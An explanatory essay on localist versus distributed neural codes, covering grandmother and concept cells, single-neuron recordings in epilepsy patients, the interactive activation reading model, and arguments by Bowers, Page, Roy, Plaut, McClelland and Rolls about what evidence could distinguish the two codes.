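# Localist and distributed neural codes: what evidence could tell them apart

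## Localist and distributed codes, and what counts as evidence

A neural code is the relation between the activity of neurons and the things that activity represents, such as letters, words, faces or people. Neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about what form this relation takes in the brain. In a localist code for faces, each face a person knows has at least one neuron dedicated to it. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many neurons represents each face, and every one of those neurons also helps to represent many other faces. The same alternatives exist for artificial neural networks, in which simple computing elements called nodes pass activity to one another along weighted connections. A "unit" is either one neuron in a brain or one node in an artificial network.

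One seemingly direct way to decide between the two codes is to record from single neurons while showing a person or an animal many pictures, and note which pictures make each neuron fire. Researchers often find neurons that respond to several different things. Most defenders of localist codes expect this even of a neuron dedicated to one thing, although such responses seem to count against the neuron being dedicated. The dispute is therefore partly about how far an observation that both sides expect can favour either of them.

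### The two definitions

The usual definitions come from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a founding text of neural-network modelling in psychology. A local representation uses "one computing element for each entity". In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

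A localist code for eight people uses eight units, one per person, so activity in any one unit identifies a person. A distributed code can represent the same eight people with three units that are each either on or off, because three such units have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint states, one per person. Each unit is then on for four people, so knowing the state of one unit narrows the eight people to four, and identifying an individual requires all three.

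In a distributed code, many neurons represent each thing, and each neuron helps represent many things. A brain with a thousand interchangeable neurons dedicated to one face would therefore still use a localist code, and most localist theories do assume such spare copies. A distributed code also doesn't require the whole brain to take part in everything. Hinton and colleagues expected separate regions for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each region.

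They preferred distributed codes partly because such networks generalize as they learn. Someone who hears that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a little more likely that gorillas do. A distributed network does this without any added mechanism. Learning the fact changes the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee", and many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the effects of the gorilla pattern change too. In a localist network, the chimpanzee and gorilla units have separate connections, so learning the fact about chimpanzees doesn't change the effects of the gorilla unit. Designers of localist networks commonly fix this by letting activity spread, so that the chimpanzee unit partly activates the units for similar animals.

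The repair makes the two codes harder to tell apart. Once activity spreads, thinking of one animal activates many units, and each unit becomes active for many animals, so from outside the network looks like a distributed one. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged that the two systems are hard to distinguish cleanly. The main difference they identified was that the localist network still has a particular unit that serves as a "handle" for the concept, to which a name or another arbitrary fact can attach.

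### One network, two codes

*An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) describes a computer model of reading built to explain why people identify a briefly shown letter more accurately inside a word than on its own. The model's lowest level has units for visual features, the strokes that make up printed letters. The middle level has a unit for each letter in each of four positions, and the top level has a unit for each of 1,179 four-letter English words. A letter unit excites the units for words that have that letter in that position and inhibits the other word units. Word units inhibit one another and excite the units for their own letters.

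People usually describe this as a localist model because each word has its own unit. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, pointed out that the description is incomplete until it specifies the things being represented. The letter level is localist for letters, because each unit there stands for one letter in one position, such as T in first position. But the same level is distributed for words, because TIME activates four letter units at once, and the unit for an initial T also responds to THIS, TOCK and every other word that begins with T. A code is therefore localist or distributed only relative to a particular set of things to be represented, called the entity set.

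An experimenter who recorded from the initial-T unit while showing only whole words would find that it responds to dozens of them. The experimenter might well conclude that the network uses a distributed code, which would be correct for words at that level but would miss that the unit detects only one thing, a T at the start of a word.

The word level, where the code really is localist for words, raises a different difficulty. When the model receives BLUR, the unit for "blur" becomes strongly active, but the unit for "blue" becomes partly active too. The reason lies in the strengths that McClelland and Rumelhart gave to the connections. A fully active letter unit adds 0.07 to the input of each word that contains it in the right position and subtracts 0.04 from the input of each word that does not. If a word shares *s* of its four letters with the word on display, its net input from the letter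 level is therefore

0.07*s* − 0.04(4 − *s*) = 0.11*s* − 0.16.

The input is 0.28 for "blur" itself, which has four matches, 0.17 for "blue", which has three, and 0.06 for a word with two. It is negative only for words with one match or none, so every word that shares at least two letters with the displayed word is pushed upwards.

Word units then inhibit one another, which increases the differences in their activation. In a run that McClelland and Rumelhart reported in detail, the input fitted WORK, but its last letter could still have been K or R. The "work" unit reached an activation of about 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. The "word" unit, which matches the first three letters, rose at first and then fell below its resting level as "work" suppressed it. Whether "word" counts as having responded to WORK depends on when its activation is measured and how much activation is required.

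The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, a leading defender of localist codes in the brain, bases his position on the distinction between what a neuron responds to and what it codes for. A unit responds to anything that changes its activity, but it codes only for what its activity stands for in the system. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers describes a neuron that fires most strongly to one familiar thing and less strongly to similar things, with recognition occurring when its firing passes some threshold. Plaut and McClelland complained that Bowers had never defined "codes for", and they interpreted it as referring to where knowledge resides. In the reading model, the knowledge that TIME is a word lies entirely in the connections of one unit. If that unit is deleted, the model no longer treats TIME as a word, no matter how many other units the letters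 still activate.

The model's designers can check this because they wrote down every connection. Nobody has a wiring diagram for the human brain's knowledge of words or people, and researchers mostly have only a record of responses.

### Grandmother cells

The best-known localist idea is the grandmother cell, a neuron dedicated to one familiar person, object or other complex thing. The name comes from a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1969, which Gross (2002) recounts in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however she appears, and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy then remembers a red dress but not who wore it, and the surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist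 Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells gnostic neurons. Lettvin's story has thousands of cells for one mother, and Gross also allows for many grandmother cells per grandmother, so losing one or two need not erase the memory of her.

### How researchers record from single neurons

Doctors do not implant electrodes in healthy people's brains for research, so researchers record from epilepsy patients who need them for medical reasons. In about a quarter of people with epilepsy, drugs fail to control the seizures, and surgeons may then consider removing the tissue where the seizures begin. If scans and scalp recordings do not locate that tissue, surgeons implant thin probes and monitor the patient in hospital for days or weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers record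 from individual neurons during this period. Microwires 0.04 millimetres thick extend a few millimetres from the tip of each probe and pick up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons. Many of the probes are in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for forming new memories.

One wire usually picks up spikes from several neurons. Researchers separate the neurons by the shape of their spikes, a procedure called spike sorting. In one 16-minute recording, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes on a single wire and sorted them into five clusters. One cluster, with 4 percent of the spikes, responded strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin. Another, with 1 percent, responded to the Taj Mahal. When the shapes are too similar to separate, researchers keep the mixture and label it a multi-unit, as opposed to a single unit.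 This matters for any argument that relies on a unit responding to a second thing, because a multi-unit that responds to two things may consist of two neurons that each respond to one.

Neurons sometimes fire for no apparent reason, so researchers need a rule for what counts as a response. They usually require the spikes that follow a picture to exceed a threshold, set at the neuron's average activity beforehand plus some multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how much that activity normally varies. If background activity followed a bell curve, about 2 percent of pictures would pass a threshold of two standard deviations by chance, or roughly two in a session of ninety. Almost none would pass a threshold of five. Spike counts from nearly silent neurons do not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a guide. Researchers who set a strict threshold miss weak responses that are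 real, but those who set a lenient one mistake noise for responses to additional pictures. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, raise this last objection to a recent study of the same brain region, which showed each picture once and used a threshold of two standard deviations.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported the recordings that brought grandmother cells back into serious discussion. The researchers recorded from eight patients in 21 sessions. In a screening session, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview about the patient's interests. The researchers then identified the pictures that had made at least one unit respond. In a testing session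 soon afterwards, they showed three to eight different views of each of those people or things, along with other pictures, for a total of about 89 pictures. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, while the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a face.

The researchers counted a unit as responding to a picture if its median spike count over the six showings exceeded the background average by five standard deviations and was at least two. They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single units and 650 were multi-units. Only 132 units, or 13 percent, responded to any picture. Those units responded on average to 2.8 percent of the pictures tested, or two to three pictures per session.

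A single unit in one patient's left hippocampus responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures in the session, including those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. The unit fired an average of 0.02 spikes in a 0.7-second window before a picture appeared, and nearly five in response to a picture of Aniston. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry". Since a drawing and a string of letters have no visual features in common, the unit was responding to something more abstract than an image. Later work found units that also respond to a spoken name, and researchers now use the term concept cells for neurons that respond to one person or thing in all these forms.

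To test whether a unit favoured one person, the researchers gradually lowered the response threshold, comparing the share of that person's pictures above it with the share of all other pictures above it. They summarised these comparisons as a score, which is 1 if every picture of the person produces more spikes than every other picture and about 0.5 if the unit responds no differently to that person. The Aniston unit scored 1.00. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 scored higher for their preferred person or thing than for any of 99 random groupings of the pictures, and the median score of those 51 was 0.94.

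A unit with a high score may still have more than one preference. If a unit responded equally to seven pictures of Aniston and seven of someone else, and to nothing else among the 87, it would still score about 0.96 for Aniston, because it would respond more strongly to her pictures than to 73 of the remaining 80. Eight of the 51 units did respond to two individuals, or to an individual and an object. Six of those eight were multi-units, which leaves two cases in which one neuron very probably gave both responses.

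One multi-unit in the recordings responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient took both buildings for the Sydney Opera House, so the researchers counted them as one entity. The relevant entity set was therefore the set of landmarks as the patient identified them.

The next day, the researchers repeated the experiment with many more pictures related to Aniston, and the Aniston unit also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. Three of the researchers later described this result in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*. There are several competing explanations of the response to Kudrow, with different consequences for the two codes.

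Quian Quiroga and colleagues were careful from the start not to claim that they had found neurons "coding uniquely for discrete percepts", and they gave three reasons. First, some of their units responded to more than one individual. Second, half an hour of pictures covers only a tiny part of what a patient could recognise, so a unit that responded to one person in the session might have responded to others outside it. Third, if a neuron responded to just one of the thousands of things a person knows, a set of about ninety pictures would usually miss it. Their frequent success therefore suggests that each neuron responds to more than one thing, though how many can only be estimated. This last reason is somewhat weaker because the researchers picked familiar faces and tailored the set to each patient, which made finding an effective picture more likely under either code.

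The same results were also evidence against the opposite extreme, in which recognising a person requires activity in a very large population of broadly responsive neurons. The researchers argued that each neuron should then respond to many pictures with similar basic features, but most of the neurons they recorded responded to very few. They described the code as sparse, meaning that few neurons respond to any one thing, and placed it somewhere between the extremes.

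### Falsifying a hypothesis and making it less likely

An observation falsifies a hypothesis when the two cannot both be true. If the recording is sound, the neuron's response to Lisa Kudrow falsifies the hypothesis that it responds only to Jennifer Aniston. No recording could prove that hypothesis because, as Plaut and McClelland note, one would have to test the neuron on all possible things.

"This neuron codes for Jennifer Aniston" is a different claim, and it is compatible with the response to Kudrow if a neuron can respond to one person while standing for another, as the "blue" unit responds to BLUR. The claim that the medial temporal lobe as a whole uses a localist code for people is even harder to refute with a single observation. It requires each person in the entity set to have at least one dedicated neuron, and it allows any number of other neurons that serve several people. To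 refute it outright, researchers would have to show that some familiar person has no dedicated neuron. The region contains about a billion neurons, and the 2005 study sampled 993 units.

Evidence can make a hypothesis less probable without contradicting it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this effect by dividing the probability of the observation under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 3 in favour of a distributed code triples the odds on that code, for example from even to three to one.

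The reading model shows why the details of a second response matter as much as its existence. Its word level is localist by construction, yet its connections make some early response of the "blue" unit to BLUR almost inevitable. An observer would therefore be wrong to conclude from that response that the word level is distributed. A strong response of the same unit to GIFT would be stronger evidence for a distributed code. The two words share no letters, so the input from the letter level would be −0.16, and a localist code of this design would almost never produce such a response, whereas a distributed code might well. Whether the response to Kudrow is more like the one to BLUR or the one to GIFT depends on how a neuron dedicated to Aniston would behave when the patient sees her co-star, and localists and their critics start from different expectations about that.

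## The localist position: a neuron can respond to many things and stand for one

Psychologists who defend localist codes hold a looser view of the grandmother cell than popular accounts, which usually describe it as one neuron for one person. Mike Page, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, doubts that anyone ever thought of it as an all-or-nothing detector, fully active for one's grandmother and silent even for one's great-aunt. Quanta Magazine's *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025) describes it as a single neuron "hidden somewhere among the 86 billion in your brain", and in its version of Lettvin's story the surgeon deletes one cell and with it all memory of the patient's mother.

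### What localists commit themselves to

Page (2017) gives the most exact definition, in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*. A model is localist for a type of entity, such as faces, if every familiar face has at least one unit that "responds maximally" to it. This maximal activity must also serve to indicate that the system has detected that specific face, in whatever sense matters for the task. Page intends the definition to rule out "semi-localist" codes.

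The theory needs units only for familiar things, which limits their number. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao argued in an interview that a brain could not have a cell for every person it might recognise, because there are six billion people and far fewer cells for faces. Bowers replied that a brain needs dedicated neurons only for the faces it has learned, and that no localist ever proposed neurons for unfamiliar words, novel faces or novel thoughts. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) raise the same objection to studies that looked for dedicated neurons using faces the subjects did not know.

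A dedicated unit also responds, less strongly, to things that resemble the one it stands for. Page's grandmother and great-aunt looked alike, so a cell for the great-aunt should respond quite strongly to a picture of the grandmother but hardly at all to one of Giant Haystacks, an enormous British wrestler. An experimenter who knew only that the picture showed either the grandmother or the wrestler could tell which from the great-aunt cell's response, although the cell codes for neither. This would work even with faces that had never been seen before, because the resemblance doesn't depend on earlier exposure.

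If so many units respond, the model needs a rule for which response counts as recognition. Bowers proposes a threshold, so that the system identifies a person when that person's neuron fires beyond some level. Page also describes a competition, in which the most active unit determines the identification and may set off later steps such as naming. The two rules can give different results. Suppose the grandmother's units have been lost and her picture drives the great-aunt unit to 80 percent of its maximum. With a threshold at 90 percent, the viewer recognises nobody, but under competition alone the viewer names the great-aunt. Competition alone would also give every stranger a name, since some unit is always the most active, so a workable model probably needs a threshold too.

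Page recommends having spare copies of each unit to protect against the loss of a single one. A unit may be a neuron, a group of neurons called a cell assembly, or a minicolumn, which is a narrow vertical chain of roughly a hundred neurons in the cortex. If the neurons in a cell assembly also belong to assemblies that represent other people, the code is distributed by Hinton and colleagues' definition. A localist must therefore mean an assembly whose neurons help represent only one thing.

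Localism also allows distributed codes elsewhere in the same system. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology: a localist manifesto*, Page (2000) characterises a model as localist if it has localist representations, even if it also has distributed ones. The reading model, for instance, contains both. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin go further and conclude from the 2005 recordings that grandmother cells *must* be accompanied by other cells that carry a distributed code of the input. Page opposes "thoroughgoing" distributed representation, the view that no level of the system needs units for words or faces.

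### Why anyone would want such units

One argument for localist codes is that distributed codes can become ambiguous when two things are present at once. Suppose a distributed code has three on-off units, and Ann turns on only the first, Bob only the second, and Carol the first and second together. When Ann and Bob appear together, they produce exactly the pattern for Carol. Modellers call this the superposition catastrophe, and Bowers (2017), in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, counts it among the key arguments for localism. In a localist code, Ann's unit and Bob's unit would both be on, with no ambiguity. The three-unit example exaggerates the problem a brain would face. With thousands of units and only a few active for each person, the sum of two patterns will seldom match a third, though it may still be hard to separate into the original two.

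The other argument is based on how selective the recorded neurons are. Bowers told Discover (2009) that it was striking to find a neuron that responds to only one face out of a hundred. Like the 2005 results, this is evidence against codes in which each face activates a large share of the neurons, but it is much weaker evidence against a sparse distributed code.

### For every familiar thing, some unit

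Page's definition has an unusual logical form. Its first clause claims that for every familiar thing, some unit responds more strongly to that thing than to any other familiar thing.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, stressed that these kinds of claims differ in whether evidence can prove or refute them. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. One black swan also proves "there is a black swan", but an unsuccessful search doesn't refute it, because the bird may be somewhere else. In the 1950s, Popper's colleague John Watkins wrote about what he called all-and-some statements, which combine the two forms, such as "every event has a cause". An event with no known cause doesn't refute this statement, since the cause may be undiscovered, and a thousand events with known causes don't prove it, since the next one may have none.

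The localist claim is similarly hard to test when researchers have only a sample. If none of the neurons they record fires most for Jennifer Aniston, one they did not record might. If one does, it might fire even more for someone they did not show the patient. Even if they proved the claim for Aniston, they would still have to prove it for everyone else the patient knows.

A failed search can count at least slightly against localism. How much depends on how many neurons the localist expects to stand for the same thing, a number localists seldom specify. In Lettvin's story, the surgeon found 18,000 cells for one mother. If 18,000 neurons for a given person were scattered at random among the billion or so in the medial temporal lobe, a sample of 993, the size of the 2005 study, would have about a 1.8 percent chance of including one. Missing them all would be 98 percent likely under localism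 and certain if no such neurons existed, so a miss would be very weak evidence. With a million such neurons, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 63 percent, and a miss would be stronger evidence against localism.

The localist claim about familiar people could in principle be tested with a complete record, because one person has a finite number of neurons and knows a finite number of people, whereas events have no known end. The record would be a table with a row for every neuron, a column for every familiar person, and the strength of each response in the cells. The largest entry in each row would show which person that neuron responds to most strongly. If a column contained none of these largest entries, the localist claim would be false for that brain and that set of people. If every column contained at least one, the first clause of Page's definition would be true. The obstacle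 to this test is the size of the table.

A localist could defend the claim in two other ways, even against a complete table. The first is to argue that the dedicated neurons are in a different part of the brain. Bowers answered one set of monkey recordings this way. Page considers the argument valid but unsatisfying, since anyone could always say that their preferred code is elsewhere. Page instead accepts that the recordings came from the right place and uses a simulation to argue that a localist code would produce them too. The second is to argue that a person with no dedicated neuron was not really familiar to the patient. To check this, researchers need a test of familiarity that doesn't depend on the neurons, such as whether the patient can name the person from a photograph.

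### A random code in which everything is some unit's favourite

A mark in every column would support localism less than it seems to. An invented example shows why.

Take 100 people and a set of units with no dedicated function of any kind. Each unit's response to each person is a random number. Every unit still has one strongest response, simply because one of a hundred random numbers is the largest, and each person is equally likely to be the one who gets it. Now add units one at a time and note whose favourite has turned up. The first unit always supplies a new person. Once *k* people are covered, the next unit supplies a new one with probability (100 − *k*)/100, so the expected wait is 100/(100 − *k*) units. The expected total is the sum of the waits:

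100 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 519.

It takes about 519 units, on average, for each of the 100 people to be the preferred stimulus of at least one unit. Covering the last person accounts for an average of 100 of those units. With 1,000 units, the chance that all 100 people are covered is above 99 percent. For somebody who knows 10,000 people and things, the expected total is about 98,000 units, far fewer than the billion neurons of the medial temporal lobe.

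A large enough random code therefore satisfies the clause about maximal responses, even though no unit in it is dedicated to anyone. A code with only 100 random units would fail, because about 37 of the 100 people would not evoke the maximal response of any unit. But the clause excludes very little in brains, because they have so many neurons.

Only Page's other requirement, that maximal activity should indicate detection, is left to separate a localist code from a random one. If the random responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a unit's strongest response to the 100 people averages 0.990 and its second strongest 0.980. Because the brain is noisy, a later stage that treated activity above some threshold as "this is Ann" would constantly confuse Ann with the person who evoked the second-strongest response. That person would be no more like Ann than anyone else, whereas in Page's account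 the people who evoke nearly as strong a response are her relatives and lookalikes. Later neurons could still identify people very well by combining many random units, but the code would then be distributed.

A table of responses can show that a unit responds much more strongly to one stimulus than to any other, which makes the unit more suitable as a detector. It can't show that the rest of the brain uses the unit as one. Even a complete table could refute localism but not prove it, because proof would also require knowing what later neurons do with each unit's activity.

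### What "codes for" means

Localists require a unit to code for one thing, however many things it responds to. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes Bowers's 2009 definition, in which a localist unit "codes for one familiar thing" and plays no direct part in representing any other. The unit's output must also be interpretable by itself.

Plaut and McClelland complained that the key phrase had no definition, and they thought Bowers was confusing activity with knowledge. In the kind of network they build, a pattern of activity is the system's interpretation of its current input, while its lasting knowledge is in the strengths of the connections. Activity can therefore be widespread even when knowledge is localised, as in the reading model's response to BLUR. Localists have been insisting on more or less the same point, and it follows that records of activity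 alone are poor evidence about where the knowledge is.

Their main example was a disagreement about the letter level of the reading model. Bowers denied that the four active letter units form a distributed representation of TIME, because he thought such a pattern should support the same functions as the word unit. Plaut and McClelland thought his denial was plainly wrong as a claim about activity. The retina's activity carries all the information needed to recognise an object, even though later areas have to transform that information before anyone can recognise the object. They granted that Bowers's denial makes perfect sense as a claim about knowledge, since the letter units store no knowledge of which strings are words.

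In his 2010 reply to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers emphasized identification. A tulip "is identified when the tulip cell is activated beyond some threshold". Together with the 2009 definition, this gives "codes for" a usable meaning. A unit codes for tulips if its crossing the threshold is what makes the system identify a tulip. This criterion is close to Page's detection clause but differs from Plaut and McClelland's reading, because a unit could have incoming connections that pick out tulips perfectly while no later unit used its output. Such a unit would hold knowledge about tulips but would not code for them by the identification criterion.

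Both readings make the dispute about causes, so a list of the pictures that made a neuron fire is indirect evidence. This is a problem for localists as well as their critics. If a response to Lisa Kudrow does not show that a neuron codes for Kudrow, then seven responses to Jennifer Aniston do not show that it codes for Aniston.

Years earlier, Plaut and McClelland (2000) had made a related complaint about Page's commitment to units with a stated meaning. In *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, they called the proposal too unconstrained to support effective theorising, and preferred to let a network learn its own representations and then examine them. The complaint still has some force. Bowers (2025) told a critic on social media that grandmother cells are consistent with two findings the critic had raised against them, that many neurons respond to any single input and that neurons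 respond to several inputs. That may well be right, but these findings don't support the theory until someone works out how many neurons it predicts will respond to each input, and how many inputs each neuron will respond to. Bowers pointed the critic to an article that tries to quantify this.

### People, tulips and pieces of toast

A localist also has to say which things get their own units. A grandmother is an easy case because she is one person, seen many times. Plaut and McClelland asked about a particular tulip in a vase on McClelland's dining table and the piece of toast that Bowers might have eaten on the morning of 28 February 2009. Bowers would have seen that piece of toast only once. Recognising it as toast must have depended on his experience with other pieces, so it can't have required a neuron for that one.

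The obvious repair is one unit for toast in general, like the reading model's one unit for all printed instances of TIME. Plaut and McClelland replied that toast comes in many kinds, differing in the bread, the toasting and what people spread on it. Wherever the localist stops adding units for subvarieties, some distinction the units don't represent will matter on some occasion. If each past piece of toast has its own unit instead, many of those units must contribute to recognising the next piece, so the knowledge is again spread over many units.

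Bowers replies that a person needs a dedicated unit only for something they can identify. McClelland needs a unit for that one tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the distinctive look of each flower may come from the neurons active alongside that unit at all levels of the visual system. This answers the worry about numbers and defines which things the localist claim covers. It also means that a pattern over many neurons represents the finer distinctions. Localists who accept distributed codes at other levels can accept this, but their theory then accounts for naming the flower and not for most of what is involved in seeing it.

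Bowers calls the things that have their own units "familiar categories", and he includes individual people among them. Max Coltheart, a cognitive psychologist sympathetic to local representation, objected in a comment on Bowers's blog that your grandmother is one thing, not a class of things. In *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation* (2017), Coltheart reserves "grandmother cell" for a unit that responds selectively to one particular object, such as one's own car. He uses Konorski's term "gnostic unit" for a unit that responds to all cars. He counts both as local representations, so disproving grandmother cells would not disprove localism.

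Bowers answered that neurons may categorise at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to any hand works at a basic level, and the Aniston neuron at a subordinate one. A person can in a sense be a category, because the brain receives many different images of Aniston, never Aniston herself, and has to treat them as equivalent. Bowers is classifying these inputs to the brain rather than objects in the world, as Coltheart does.

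This disagreement over definitions affects which claims a second response can count against. A neuron that fires equally for two cars is not a grandmother cell for either, but it may be a gnostic unit for cars. If researchers decide which kind of unit they were looking for only after seeing the responses, they can nearly always find a category that fits. In *The Value of Failure in Science*, a study of the history of the grandmother cell idea, the philosopher Barwich (2019) found that scientists often mentioned the two meanings together without distinguishing them. Barwich thinks this vagueness helped the idea seem better supported than it was, and that neuroscientists mostly forgot about grandmother cells without disproving them.

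### Roy's wider version

Asim Roy, who works on information systems at Arizona State University, takes localism much further than Page or Bowers. *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) claims that the brain uses localist codes widely, from the earliest stages of the senses onwards. Its only test for a localist code is whether a cell's activity has "meaning and interpretation" without reference to other cells. Roy takes the idea partly from the vision researcher Simon Thorpe, who wrote in 1995 that in a local code "activity in individual units can be interpreted directly", while in a distributed code one must know the state of the other units.

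By this test, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges at one angle is localist. The reading model's unit for an initial T is also localist, even though it responds to dozens of words, because it has a clear meaning as a letter. Roy also cites as evidence a neuron that fired to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and one that fired to a spider and a snake but not to other animals.

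Roy's main example is an experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues (2010), in which epilepsy patients controlled a picture with their thoughts. The researchers first found four neurons in each patient that each responded to a different image. They then superimposed two of the images, for example Jennifer Aniston and the actor Josh Brolin, and asked the patient to concentrate on one. Every tenth of a second, a computer compared the neurons' firing and made one image more visible and the other fainter. Patients brought the target fully into view in 596 of 864 trials (69 percent). Roy concludes that the firing of the Aniston neuron by itself meant that the patient was thinking of Aniston. But the computer had only four images to consider, and the researchers had picked neurons that responded to them, so a neuron that also responded to fifty other people would have worked just as well if none of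 those people were among the four.

Roy (2017), in *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, distinguishes two senses of a neuron's "meaning". The first, used by scientists, is the correlation between the neuron's responses and the collection of stimuli that cause them. The second is its meaning to the brain, which is the further knowledge that its firing sets off. Seeing a robin, for example, brings to mind that it is a bird and can fly. The first sense is extremely broad, because any neuron that responds reliably to anything has such a collection of stimuli. So in a post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Roy treats a place cell, a neuron that fires when an animal is at a certain spot, as localist even if it represents different places in different surroundings. McClelland had offered the same cells as an example of distributed coding.

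Roy (2020), in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, adds that a neuron with a meaning of its own cannot by definition belong to a population code, in which many neurons jointly represent each thing. The initial-T unit is hard to reconcile with this rule because it has a meaning of its own and is also one of the four units whose joint activity represents TIME. Roy had earlier answered that such patterns are a property of the model and not of its units, but accepting this means giving up the usual definition, in which a code is localist or distributed relative to a set of entities.

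Page's version is easier to refute than Roy's, because it fails if even one familiar face has no unit that serves to detect it. In Roy's version, a neuron may represent two places, or two towers, and still be localist as long as an observer can interpret its firing. Finding that a neuron responds to a second thing could therefore never, by itself, count against Roy's version.

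## The distributed position, and whether it can be falsified

Most neuroscientists who reject grandmother cells believe that the brain represents people and objects with distributed codes. They base their case partly on recordings and partly on what distributed codes can do that localist codes supposedly can't.

### What overlapping patterns make possible

Edmund Rolls, who draws on recordings from thousands of neurons, mostly in monkeys, gives a long list of such advantages. In *Cortical coding*, Rolls (2016) starts with the dot product, in which a neuron multiplies the firing of each input neuron by the strength of the connection and adds up the results. If your grandmother activates 20 input neurons, each with a connection of strength 1 to the same receiving neuron, the total input is 20. If she takes off her glasses and two of the 20 stop firing, the total is still 18, while a stranger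 who activates five of them produces only 5. The receiving neuron therefore generalises to her new appearance without further learning.

Rolls thinks a local cell either fires or doesn't, so a localist would need separate cells for the grandmother with glasses, the grandmother in a hat, and so on. But Page's cells don't work that way, and the receiving neuron in the example could be dedicated to the grandmother and still respond when the glasses are missing, because its inputs are distributed. Rolls partly anticipates this reply. He says localists may relax their definition, and that it will be interesting to see how close they come to a sparse distributed code.

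Plaut and McClelland made a better version of the argument in 2000. They pointed out that localist units generalise only because their input patterns overlap, and that Page had not explained how a brain comes to have patterns that overlap in useful ways. Distributed networks can learn such patterns. In 1986 Hinton trained a network on the relationships within two analogous families, using inputs that did not indicate which people were alike, and the network learned the similarities. In some runs single units came to represent nationality, generation or branch of the family, but more often the network spread these properties over several units. This is a good reason to expect distributed codes somewhere in the system, which Page accepts, but it leaves open whether there are also units for individual people that receive input from those codes.

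One argument for distributed codes is their capacity. A hundred units can represent at most a hundred people if each person needs a dedicated unit. If each person activates five of the hundred, there are 75,287,520 possible patterns. A brain couldn't use them all, since two patterns that share four units are easy to confuse, but it could still represent far more than a hundred people. Rolls expects the number of things a population can represent to grow roughly in proportion to the number of neurons under a local code and exponentially under a distributed one. He interprets measurements from monkeys as showing exponential growth.

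It is less clear whether brains need this capacity. A localist code is wasteful, but it would fit in the medial temporal lobe. If someone knows 10,000 people and things, and the code dedicates 1,000 duplicate neurons to each, it would need 10 million neurons, or 1 percent of the billion in that region.

Spare copies also weaken two of Rolls's other arguments. One is that when a single neuron dies, a local code may lose its representation of a person, while a distributed code only becomes a little less accurate. The other concerns attractors, which are patterns of activity that neurons sustain by exciting one another after the stimulus has gone. Attractors probably hold items in short-term memory. Rolls notes that a single neuron couldn't keep itself active, because its connection to itself would be one among about 10,000. But a thousand neurons dedicated to the same person could excite one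 another.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Another argument concerns neurons with mixed selectivity, whose responses depend on several variables at once. The mixing is nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. For example, a neuron might respond to squares only if they are blue.

A task from Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, shows why this could be useful. Two macaques saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square predicted a reward, and so did green followed by a diamond. The other two pairings predicted none. Take one unit *C* that is 1 for blue and 0 for green, and another unit *S* that is 1 for a square and 0 for a diamond. A simple readout, of the kind a single later neuron could perform, gives each unit a weight, adds a constant *b*, and predicts a reward if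 the total is positive:

*w*₁*C* + *w*₂*S* + *b*.

No choice of weights works. The totals for the two rewarded pairs are *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* and *b*, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*. The totals for the two unrewarded pairs, *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b*, add up to the same amount. But the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative.

If we add a mixed unit *M* that is 1 only for a blue square, the readout 1 − 2*C* − 2*S* + 4*M* is +1 for both rewarded pairs and −1 for both unrewarded ones.

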